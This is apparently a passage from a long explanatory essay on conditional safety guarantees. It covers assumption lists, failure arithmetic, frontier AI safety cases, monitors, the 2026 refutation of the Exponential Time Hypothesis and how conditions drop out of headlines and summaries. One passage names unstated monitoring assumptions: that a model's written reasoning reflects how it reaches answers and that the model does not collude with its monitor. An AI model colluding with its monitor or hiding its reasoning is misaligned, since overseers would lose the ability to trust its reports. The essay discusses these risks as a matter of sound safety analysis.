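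Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument helps when the first might be flawed. If each of two arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The truck's maker could support the proof with a long trial in the buyer's own building, which relies on different assumptions. The trial and the proof would still share some assumptions, such as that nobody will change the floor.

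Andrew Dickson wrote in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that estimating how often a DNA synthesis machine will make a dangerous pathogen, even at 1 per cent, is much less interesting than guaranteeing that it never will. The arithmetic mostly supports Dickson, since a proof about a physical machine becomes a probability once somebody counts the doubts. A 2.5 per cent risk would be terrible for a pathogen, but it may be a reasonable starting point for a truck, because the engineer knows which five doubts to reduce.

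### How sure is sure enough

British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its main protection system, which relied on software, was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the new limit.

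In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe hearing, at one stage, from people who were reasonably confident of one in 10,000 and so felt they could treat one in 1,000 as certain.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. If an expert believes that the chance of failure is at most y, and has doubt x about that, the overall chance of failure could be as high as

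x + y − xy

The overall bound is δ plus the chance that A is false, minus a small overlap. To claim one in 1,000 overall, an expert has to be 99.91 per cent sure of one in 10,000. An expert who is 99 per cent sure of one in 100,000 can claim only about one in 100, because the 1 per cent doubt is much larger than one in 100,000.

Testing quickly lowers the claimed chance of failure. Suppose the expert is 99 per cent sure that the chance of failure is below 0.05 per cent. The overall claim is 1.05 per cent before any tests and 0.057 per cent after 50 demands without a failure. Most of the initial figure came from the possibility that the system always fails, which the first successful test rules out.

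But Bishop and colleagues assume that the tests represent real use and that the tester notices every failure. The truck's maker would learn very little about how it stops on a wet floor from fifty successful stops on a dry one.

### When the model can fail at any step

The arithmetic is harsher for assumptions that can fail at any moment. If the chance of a modelling error is at most 0.0001 per step, the earlier formula of Dalrymple and colleagues, (1 − ε)ⁿ, gives these figures:

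| Steps | Chance of staying safe is at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

10,000 steps take just over eight minutes for the truck, which makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, and 27 years for a system that makes one decision a day. A value for ε therefore can't be interpreted without the length of a step. To be 99 per cent sure of an eight-hour shift, the truck's maker would need an ε of about one in 57 million.

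The formula suits errors that can arrive at any step, such as a spill on the floor. Many errors are there from the start. If the maker has misjudged the grip of the floor, the model is wrong from the first second. Such errors need a separate term. If p is the chance of a permanent error, the figure becomes

(1 − p)·(1 − ε)ⁿ

With p at 2 per cent and ε at one in 100 million, the truck's maker can be at least 97.4 per cent sure that a shift will be safe. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the risk of permanent errors, which shorter shifts would not reduce.

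Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. Dividing 10,000 steps into ten runs of 1,000 helps only if the checks between runs find errors in the model or update it so that ε is smaller in the next run. Otherwise, a 90.5 per cent chance for each run compounds to the same 37 per cent over all ten.

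### The list of assumptions

To make a conditional guarantee usable, the maker can keep a list of the assumptions and record five things about each:

1. What the assumption is, in terms that somebody can measure.
2. Who vouches for it. This should be a person or organisation in a position to know.
3. How likely it is to hold, or an admission that nobody knows.
4. How anyone will notice if it fails in use.
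5. What happens then.

The third is the most tempting to fudge. If nobody knows how likely an assumption is to hold, writing "99.5 per cent" just to complete the calculation is worse than leaving the figure blank. The maker can still state the risk as "at most 2 per cent, plus the unknown chance that the floor gets wet".

Here is such a list for the earlier claim that a self-driving car will not run into the car ahead. The percentages are invented.

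| Assumption | Who vouches | Chance of failing within a year | How anyone will notice | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes give at least 4 m/s² | The garage that services the car | 0.5% | The car compares the braking it ordered with the braking it got | It slows down, keeps a bigger gap and asks for a repair |
| The software responds within 0.5 seconds | The software team | 0.1% | A separate timer | A simpler controller brakes |
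| The car measures the gap and speeds correctly | The sensor team | 1% | The radar and the camera disagree | The car assumes the smaller gap, and pulls over if they keep disagreeing |
| The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | The regulator that chose the figure | Unknown | The radar measures its braking | The car brakes as hard as it can, and the maker reports the event |
| Nobody cuts in | Nobody | 100% | The sensors see a car entering the lane | The car drops back |

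The known figures add up to 1.6 per cent, but the last row assumes that nobody cuts in. Somebody certainly will within a year, so the overall limit is above 100 per cent and the claim is worthless for a year of driving. The maker has to restrict the claim to the stretches between one cut-in and the next, or prove something about cut-ins too. Writing the list down makes this obvious, whereas the phrase "provided that nobody cuts in" looks harmless in a sentence.

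Monitoring also changes the arithmetic, because a failure that somebody catches in time need not cause harm:

chance of harm ≤ δ + chance that an assumption fails uncaught + chance of harm after a catch

If the monitors catch nine failures in ten, the middle term for the truck drops from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent. The last term depends on the backup. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their example, the backup has a more modest specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings, but those assumptions still belong on the list.

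In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues want a self-driving car's monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot do all three, because telling real obstacles from false alarms takes complicated software. For example, a monitor that brakes only when at least 10 per cent of the laser scanner's readings come from nearby objects will miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer. A more sensitive monitor may brake for snowflakes.

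In their alternative, the car's main software does the harder job of picking out laser readings that show a clear path ahead. The monitor only checks that these readings cover the lane densely enough and that they are genuine, which it can verify from the scanner's cryptographic signatures. Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to simulate snow. The maker no longer has to assume that the main software filters out snow correctly, but still has to trust the scanner, the brakes and the monitor's own rules.

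### What the standards require

Two standards for automated vehicles cover parts of such a list. IEEE 2846, from 2022, takes a set of common driving situations and lists, for each, which behaviors of other road users a model of safe driving must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It doesn't set the values, so a manufacturer can comply with it and still choose a bad one.

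UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test the case in use. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) explains that engineers attach these indicators to the claims in a safety case to see whether the underlying assumptions hold. For the car in the table, one indicator could be the number of times per million kilometres that a car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s². This would complement the on-board monitor, which reacts to a single hard-braking car, by showing the maker if 8 was the wrong figure.

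Standards have been weaker on confidence. Bishop and colleagues noted that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics, gave target failure rates but no guidance on how confident anyone should be of meeting them. A British advisory group had discussed requiring developers to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had adopted the rule when Bishop and colleagues wrote. It was meant to match the existing rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable.

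### Safety cases for frontier AI

In practice, the assumptions usually appear in a safety case. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "deploying this AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", divides it into narrower claims that together imply it, and supports those with evidence. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, can argue that a model cannot cause the harm, that their controls would prevent the harm, or that the model could cause it but can be trusted not to.

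In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a safety case of the first kind, about cyberattacks. One main branch of the case is the claim that the model would not give attackers significant help with known kinds of attack, and the other is the claim that it poses no risk of new kinds. They took a small fragment of the second branch, with seven components, and calculated that a developer would have to be 99.3 per cent sure of each component to be 95 per cent sure of the fragment. They doubt that anyone could justify such confidence in claims about future events, and a full safety case has many more components.

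They used two methods, multiplying the probabilities and adding up the doubts. Only multiplying requires independent components, although they wrote that both methods do. A developer who suspects that several claims might fail together can still add up the doubts.

These results weaken the case for long arguments in which every step has to hold. Barrett and colleagues note that the figures might improve if several different arguments supported the same claim, much as Ord and colleagues recommend. A developer could also claim less, replacing "no unacceptable risk" with a stated limit on the chance of a stated amount of damage, and might then be able to defend the claim with more confidence.

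Barrett and colleagues propose getting the probabilities by asking language models to play a panel of experts who give estimates and then revise them. Outsiders could repeat this exercise more easily than one with human experts. But the estimates can be repeatable and still wrong, and models trained on much the same text will probably share blind spots.

The most awkward problem they found concerns monitoring. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the safety case relies on noticing new attacks after release and taking the model offline within seven days. If somebody doubts that the monitoring is fast enough, the method requires assessing the remaining risk, which depends on how bad the unknown attacks would be. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb an attack and recover. That seems sensible, although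 a developer alone cannot vouch for society's resilience.

AI companies do not always write their assumptions down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published safety policies, partly on whether they state their assumptions. One policy got 50 per cent on this criterion because it acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but left most of them out. For a company that relies on automated monitoring, the missing assumptions might include that the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, and that the model and its monitor do not collude. Either could be false without anyone noticing, so these assumptions most need a named person responsible for them.

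Writing everything down can also go wrong. In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a hazard that had existed for decades. The safety case that the manufacturer had completed shortly before the accident should have identified this hazard. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. It left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified".

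*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers sometimes draw the diagrams of a safety case to document decisions they have already made. Barrett and colleagues cite experts who fear that a safety case will become a "box-checking exercise" unless outsiders examine it thoroughly. Readers can get some idea of whether a safety case was used to look for faults by asking what the engineers changed because of it. If they changed nothing, either the design had no faults or nobody was looking for them.

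The Nimrod case also shows a limit of the five-part list. Someone could complete the list by writing "open" in most of the boxes, so it is only useful if an open entry can stop the aircraft from flying.

### Dietterich's objection

This arithmetic covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to list. Tom Dietterich objected to proofs of safety in an open world for this reason, in a comment on Manheim's post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*.

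Engineers deal with known hazards by combining the failure rates of parts. A car that has to interpret its surroundings also needs a measure of its own uncertainty, so that it can drive cautiously when that uncertainty is high. Dietterich considers measuring this uncertainty a solved problem for the kind of variation found in the training data. Kinds of things that are not in that data would have to be detected as new. A novelty detector works from the car's internal description of the scene, usually the output of a neural network, and it fails if that description makes a new thing look like a familiar one. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee a description that always separates the two.

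Predicting movement is similarly difficult. Toddlers, deer and kangaroos all move differently, and companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport.

Engineers build such detectors. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike its training data. Dietterich supports this kind of work and expects better networks to improve it, and the objection is only to calling the result a guarantee.

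Dietterich adds another term to the sum, the chance that something not on the list goes wrong, which nobody can reliably estimate. This seems right for any claim about everything that might happen on a road.

But some proofs cover new kinds of object without requiring the system to recognise them. The proof about the warehouse truck would apply to a kangaroo, as long as the kangaroo moves no faster than the assumed top speed and the sensors detect it. Chow and colleagues' monitor likewise looks for a clear path and does not need to identify whatever is blocking it. A new kind of object can then cause trouble in fewer ways, for instance by moving too fast or not reflecting the laser. Engineers can test for those, although there may be others they have not thought of.

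Manheim agreed that nobody can prove open-world safety in general, but thought this was no reason to neglect narrower problems. Proving that software is free of certain bugs is worth doing even though it won't stop a con artist from talking an employee out of a password. This is a good reply as long as the safety claim covers only what has been proved.

Dietterich suggested stating the assumptions explicitly and measuring progress by how far they shrink. This is a good idea, but counting them would not work, because a maker could report an 80 per cent improvement by replacing five assumptions with one, "the system works as designed".

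A guarantee improves most clearly when its new assumption follows from the old one but not the other way round. Every car that brakes at no more than 8 m/s² also brakes at no more than 10, so a proof that relies only on the limit of 10 is better, though in the earlier example it requires five more metres of following distance. When neither list of assumptions follows from the other, it makes more sense to compare the total doubt about each list. In both cases the promised result has to stay the same, because otherwise a maker could reduce the assumptions by promising less.

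Assumptions that have been checked can also become doubtful again. Dietterich recommended the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, which describes how complex systems drift towards danger as organisations cut budgets and staff leave. The engineer who vouched for the brakes may have left two years ago. Each assumption on the list therefore needs a date, and a new owner when the current one leaves.

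### Why monitor a guarantee?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds sees a contradiction in combining monitoring with a guarantee. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he called monitoring an excellent idea but said it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

He is right that an unconditional guarantee would make a monitor pointless. With a conditional guarantee, the monitor checks whether the conditions hold, which is useful unless they are certain to. For example, even if a bridge is proven to carry 40 tonnes, it is still useful to weigh the lorries. Dalrymple and colleagues included monitors and backups in their proposal from the start.

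Part of the dispute is over the word "guaranteed". A supporter of the programme commented that "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer if the approach is one of several imperfect layers of protection. Another commenter, in the discussion of Manheim's post, liked the word because a shop can also guarantee that its goods will meet a certain standard. The comparison is apt because a shop's guarantee normally includes what the shop will do if the goods are faulty. A maker who leaves the last column of the table empty offers no such remedy.

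Hatfield-Dodds's more serious complaint is that the conditions will never be both true and useful. He called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations are feasible without being so loose that they prove nothing. He was also frustrated that advocates discuss feasibility in terms of well-understood, closed settings, but argue for the approach's importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

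The first complaint is wrong for the truck, because modeling people as obstacles with a top speed is sound for most warehouses and gives a speed limit the owner can accept. It may well be right for an AI that talks to people. Another commenter asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. The best answer was to assume that people are safe from manipulation below a certain number of bits of information, but the person who proposed it admitted that nobody knows the number.

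### When a conditional claim is empty

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a useful claim must state its conditions. But a maker can keep adding conditions until the claim cannot be wrong.

One way to test a conditional guarantee is to apply it to a machine known to be dangerous. "The truck will not hit anyone, provided that it operates safely" is true of a truck with no brakes. So is "the truck will not hit anyone, provided that nobody enters the aisles". The second claim may be useful because the owner can fence off the aisles, but the protection then comes from the fence.

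Other claims pass this test but are still nearly useless because their conditions seldom hold. One example is the guarantee for people who move no faster than 1 m/s, since most people walk faster than that. The maker should publish the share of working hours in which all the conditions hold. If that share is 30 per cent, the buyer has no guarantee for the other 70 per cent of working hours.

A conditional guarantee needs conditions that people can check. If a maker promises safety "provided that the sensors are correct" but keeps no sensor records, it can blame the sensors for any crash and nobody can show otherwise. The maker should therefore decide in advance how to measure each condition, and keep the data. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state all their assumptions, which regulators can then challenge. Regulators can only do this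 if the assumptions are specific enough to be shown false.

The number of conditions matters much less. Manheim's corrected sentence about self-driving cars excludes meteors and lightning, which is harmless because such events are rare and anyone can tell afterwards whether one happened. The problem is another condition, that pedestrians do not jump out away from a crossing "or do similar things which the car cannot dodge". A car with poor brakes can dodge very little, so the worse the car, the more crashes this condition excludes. Manheim could fix it by setting a standard that does not depend on the car, such as excluding only pedestrians whom a car that responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² could not have avoided.

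## How conditional results come to be repeated as facts

A conditional guarantee is useful only to people who know its conditions, but most people will hear about it second-hand, from a headline, brochure or summary that often leaves the conditions out. Theoretical computer science has a well-documented example. In October 2026, AI systems disproved an assumption behind hundreds of published results.

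### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a warehouse manager is choosing who works on a shift, and each rule involves at most three people, such as "Ann works, or Bob works, or Carla is off". The problem of deciding whether any choice obeys all the rules is called 3-SAT. With n workers there are 2ⁿ possible shifts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 workers. Cleverer methods need far fewer steps than checking every shift. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), the best method known in August 2026 took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or roughly 400 billion for 100 workers. But each extra worker still added about 31 per cent to the time.

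In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that there is a limit to how far the 1.307 can be lowered. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is some number c greater than 1 such that every method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, covers puzzles whose rules may involve more than three people. It states that the best possible base approaches 2 as the rules get longer, so for long enough rules no method can solve every puzzle within even 1.99ⁿ steps. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams points out in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that SETH implies ETH, so disproving ETH would also disprove SETH.

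Researchers used these hypotheses to show that other problems are hard. They translated 3-SAT into another problem, so that a fast method for that problem would also give a fast method for 3-SAT. If ETH is true, neither problem has a fast method. One example Williams lists is finding d numbers, out of n, that add up to zero. Assuming ETH, the time this takes must grow at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to d. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers had assumed ETH.

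OpenAI published its refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed within hours. Aaronson (2026) gives the new method's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Written as cⁿ, this running time has a base c that keeps falling towards 1 as n grows, which ETH rules out. The method is useless in practice. Taken literally, the formula implies that it becomes faster than the previous record-holder only at about 1.1 million variables, where both would need a number of steps with more than 130,000 digits.

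Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the version OpenAI checked in Lean gives a slightly slower running time than its paper, but still fast enough to refute ETH. It is therefore correct to say that Lean has verified that ETH is false, but a little too strong to say that it has verified the paper. Fortnow and Gasarch covered the refutation on the long-running blog *Computational Complexity* two days after the announcement, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

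In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. The theorems that begin "assuming ETH" are therefore still true, but they no longer give anyone a reason to believe their conclusions. They don't show that the conclusions are false either, so finding d numbers that add up to zero may be just as hard as everyone thought.

Paturi told AFP that the research built around ETH "would not simply disappear" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). The translations between problems are still correct, and researchers may now use them to turn fast methods for one problem into fast methods for another. But Daniel Lokshtanov, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look (NDTV, *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*).

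### From a theorem to a headline

Readers of those papers at least knew what they depended on. Readers of the news about one of the best-known results often did not.

The result concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. Turning "book" into "back" takes two changes. Biologists want to compare genomes this way, but the standard method fills in a grid with one row for each letter of one string and one column for each letter of the other. Two genomes of 3 billion letters each need a grid of 9 billion billion squares.

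Backurs and Indyk (2018) showed that an algorithm that computes edit distance in strongly subquadratic time would refute SETH, a result they first presented in 2015. "Strongly subquadratic" means that the time grows like n to some fixed power below 2, such as n^1.9. They put the condition in the paper's title, *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (Unless SETH is False)*.

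The condition did not stay prominent for long. Under its headline, MIT News' *Longstanding problem put to rest* announced a proof that the 40-year-old algorithm "is the best possible". The article went on to say that this depended on a widely held assumption, but it described the assumption as the belief that a large family of hard problems, called NP-complete, takes exponential time. That is close to ETH, which most experts believed, but the theorem needed SETH, which more of them doubted. A method that solved the shift puzzle in 1.9ⁿ steps, however long the rules, would still take exponential time, but it would refute SETH.

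MIT CSAIL, where Backurs and Indyk worked, headlined its press release *CSAIL team proves 40-year-old algorithm can't be improved upon* (2015). A science news site reprinted the release as *40-year-old algorithm proven the best possible* (2015), where SETH appears only in the paper's title at the foot of the page. The Boston Globe's headline was "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution That Doesn't Exist". A blog post by the genomics company Seven Bridges, *The 40-Year-Old Algorithm*, called edit distance "a math problem with no solution", although the 40-year-old algorithm solves it.

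The word "strongly" was also missing. Masek and Paterson had already improved on the standard method in 1980, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, so "can't be improved upon" was false whether or not SETH was true. The theorem covers only exact answers, and in 2018 Chakraborty, Das and colleagues published a strongly subquadratic method that gets within a constant factor of the right answer.

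Quanta Magazine's *A New Map Traces the Limits of Computation* (2015) restored the condition. Indyk told the magazine that the result was more accurately described as strong evidence that no more efficient method exists. Williams worried about what a funding agency would do if it believed the Globe's headline, since it would have no reason to fund work on edit distance again. An agency that stopped funding this work in 2015 would not have supported the approximate method of 2018.

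### How much confidence the condition deserved

Someone who reads that an algorithm "can't be improved upon" will probably take this as certain. Experts were less sure, and some had published how sure they were. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Lance Fortnow reported that Williams put the chance that P = NP at 20 per cent. If P = NP, 3-SAT has a fast algorithm and ETH is false, so Williams could not consistently have been more than 80 per cent sure of ETH. In his slides, Williams wrote that he believed SETH was false, that this was a minority opinion, and that there was no chance he would be proved wrong in his lifetime.

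Williams warned that his numbers are "nothing too rigorous" (quoted in Computer Science Stack Exchange, 2019), and Fortnow thought that the 20 per cent was nearly 20 points too high. But the headline hid disagreement of this size. A funder would have had good reason to give up on edit distance if they shared the majority's view of SETH, but little reason if they shared Williams's.

Since October 2026, anyone who remembers only the headline has had another problem. They don't know that their belief rested on SETH, so the news about ETH won't prompt them to reconsider it. Nor will they know that some support for it remains. In *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends*, Abboud, Hansen and colleagues (2016) derived the hardness of edit distance from a weaker assumption, about puzzles much more complicated than 3-SAT. A faster method for 3-SAT does not by itself refute that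 assumption. So the algorithm may well be close to the best possible, though for a different reason from the one in the 2015 papers.

### What "provable security" proves

Impagliazzo told AFP that the refutation of ETH in its present form does not threaten encryption, although extensions of it might. Cryptographers were arguing about conditional proofs long before the refutation, because many of them call their schemes "provably secure".

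The proof behind this label is a reduction, like those from 3-SAT. The cryptographer shows that any way to break the scheme could be used to solve a problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring a very large number. If the problem is hard, nobody can break the scheme. The proof therefore depends on at least two conditions, that the problem is hard and that the attacker does only what the definition of "break" allows. An attacker who works out the key by measuring the power a chip uses may be outside the definition.

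A proof can also guarantee much less security than the difficulty of the underlying problem suggests. Suppose the best known way to solve the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the proof turns an attack of T steps into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ × T steps. The proof then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps. A computing cluster that performs a million billion steps a second can complete 2⁶⁸ steps in under four days. The scheme could be much stronger than the proof shows.

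Koblitz and Menezes (2007) raised these problems in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, giving examples of proofs with large losses, proofs in unrealistic models, and a well-known proof whose error went unnoticed for years. They also objected to the term "provable security", because "proof" suggests certainty to people outside the field, and preferred to speak of reductionist arguments.

Some of the replies were angry. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich answered an early version, wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to, and accused Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding what the theory was for. Damgård was milder in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007), where he asked both theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a security proof means in practice. The most useful reply is in Katz and Lindell's textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*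 (2007). They agree that a scheme with a proof may still fail in the real world, but argue that the proof helps defenders know where to look. An attacker has to find a mismatch between the definition and reality or show that the assumption is false, whereas the weakness in a scheme without a proof could be anywhere.

This reply assumes that the proof is right. OCB2, which the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published in 2004, uses a standard cipher to keep messages secret and let the recipient detect tampering. It came with a security proof, and in 2009 it became part of an international standard. In 2018 Inoue and Minematsu found that an attacker who had seen the encryption of a single suitable message could forge another that the recipient would accept as genuine. Within weeks Poettering and Iwata extended the attack to read secret messages. The four published the attacks together in 2019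 in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*.

Rogaway built OCB2 from a component and proved that component secure as long as nobody uses it in two particular ways with the same settings. OCB2 breaks this condition in an unusual case involving the last block of a message, so the fault was in OCB2 and not in the standard cipher. The condition was lost between one theorem and the next in the same paper, and nobody published the consequences for 14 years.

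The theorems that assume ETH are valid, but ETH turned out to be false. OCB2's proof had a gap, although its assumption about the cipher still stands. A proof checker would probably have caught that gap, but not the falsity of ETH.

OCB2 supports one of Koblitz and Menezes's claims, that a proof can convince specialists and a standards body and still be wrong. It is weaker evidence against proofs in general, because the attacks do not work on the versions of OCB that came before and after, and the paper had stated the missing condition clearly enough for a careful reader to check.

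### How often this happens

Single cases cannot show how common the problem is. The best counts come from medicine.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in a BMJ paper on exaggeration in health news, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article it described and with the news stories that followed, 668 in all. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the article's, causal claims stronger than the article's, and conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals or cells.

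| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, which universities write and scientists usually approve. The study is observational, though, so saying that press releases cause exaggerated news would overstate its result. Press officers and journalists may both be tempted to exaggerate the same findings.

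Some of the same researchers then ran a trial, reported in *Claims of Causality in Health News* (Adams and colleagues, 2019), which randomly assigned 312 press releases to various edits, including an explicit statement that the study could not establish a cause. Press offices often ignored the edits, which weakens the randomised comparison. About 20 per cent of news stories included the statement when the release carried it, and none did otherwise. About 55 per cent of releases got into the news whether or not they were carefully worded. A caveat in a press release therefore does some good without reducing coverage, but most stories still leave it out.

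Many people now get their summaries of research from a language model. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a limit on who or what the finding applied to, moved a result from the past tense into the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts (odds ratio 4.85, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more.

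The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, and their successors may do better or worse. The kinds of error still matter because safety claims are prone to them. "In 300 trials on a dry floor, the truck stopped for every person" easily becomes "the truck stops for people". The second sentence omits the dry floor, the number of trials and the past tense, so it reads like a guarantee.

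Neither study counted how often people repeat a theorem without its condition. The conditions on medical results may also be easier to lose, since a journalist can overlook that a study used mice, whereas "assuming SETH" at least looks important. The edit-distance headlines suggest that looking important helps less than one might hope.

### Short names and what experts know

Scientists who use these short names can fairly say that they don't have time to list every condition in every sentence, and that their colleagues know the conditions anyway. This was largely true within complexity theory, where people attach conditions by habit. According to its abstract, the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* would cover the consequences of the hypotheses being true and of their being false. The theory group at MIT CSAIL (2015) announced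 the edit-distance result as "(most likely) impossible". A post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog in November 2026 opened with a note that everything in it assumed the new proofs were correct.

The defence that readers already know the conditions is weaker for people outside the field. A buyer of driverless trucks may not know what the engineer assumed in proving them safe. VIPER was a British chip that its promoters described as mathematically proved, and that wording became the subject of a lawsuit. Experts can also make mistakes when they know the conditions, as happened with the encryption scheme OCB2.

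Short names seem unavoidable. Mihir Bellare, one of the founders of practical provable security, wrote in the late 1990s that nobody proves a scheme secure, and he sometimes called the work "reductionist security" instead. Critics later asked for much the same name, but nearly everybody still says "provable security". So it is more practical to look for the short name that misleads readers least.

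"Provably" is accurate when a precise statement follows it, as in "provably returns a speed below 0.77 m/s". When the next word is "safe" or "secure", the reader has to guess which definition is meant. The word can also mean either that someone has produced a proof or that someone could.

"Guaranteed" is more likely to mislead outsiders, because they will hear a promise about what happens to them. The name Guaranteed Safe AI, for example, gives a newcomer no reason to ask about the world model that the guarantee depends on.

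Manheim added "modulo assumptions" to his title when he corrected his sentence about self-driving cars. It is the least misleading of the three phrases, because readers can at least see that conditions exist, though not which ones. Every safety claim holds modulo some assumptions, so a maker could add the phrase to all of them without changing anything. It is also jargon, and it sits in brackets at the end of the title, as "(Unless SETH is False)" did, where an editor will cut it first.

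A better label names the assumption most likely to fail and makes it hard to remove. An editor can shorten "The car will not hit the car ahead (assuming normal brakes)" by deleting the parenthetical, and the condition is lost. "A car that can brake at 4 m/s² keeps far enough back to stop" has the condition in its subject, so an editor would have to rewrite the sentence to remove it.

### Tests for an editor

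Suppose a brochure describes the warehouse truck as "provably safe around people." An editor who has the original proof could try the following.

- Make one assumption false and read the sentence again. If somebody runs at the truck, "provably safe around people" becomes false. "If nobody nearby moves faster than 2 m/s, and the brakes and sensors meet the limits on page 2, the truck will be standing still whenever it touches a person" stays true, because it promises nothing about runners.
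- Read the headline and the first sentence without the rest. Many readers, and many people who copy the text, will go no further. The MIT release fails here, although its third paragraph is careful.
- Put the summary's condition beside the original's. They should be the same condition, and not a more familiar one nearby. "In normal use" is not the same as "below 2 m/s", just as a belief about NP-complete problems is not SETH.
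- Replace the label with whatever was proved or measured. If "provably secure" turns into "no attack of fewer than 2⁶⁸ steps, if factoring is hard", the writer may decide that the label was doing too much.
- Check the tense, and who or what the sentence is about. "The trucks stopped in all 300 trials" reports a test, and "the truck stops" predicts the future.
- Ask for the sentence that the author would bet on. Indyk's "strong evidence" is roughly what this produces. It would have been a reasonable bet in 2015, and it would not have embarrassed anyone in 2026.
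- Search for the assumption by name. When ETH fell, anyone could find the papers that depended on it by searching for those three letters. A maker who learns that its brakes are weaker than it thought needs to find every manual, contract and web page that relied on 1 m/s², and the ones that read only "provably safe" will not turn up.

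## Outside reviewers as judges

Readers of an AI company's safety claim often can't check whether a summary has left out a condition, because part of the original argument is confidential. Some companies therefore show the full argument to an outside reviewer, a person or body, other than the developer, that examines a safety claim and reports on it.

The fullest public record of this work is a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR has agreed with Anthropic's conclusions each time, but has become more critical of the reasons Anthropic gave for them.

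### What a reviewer decides

A reviewer first has to find out what the developer is claiming and what depends on it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had trouble with this step because they could not tell whether the case had supported a release.

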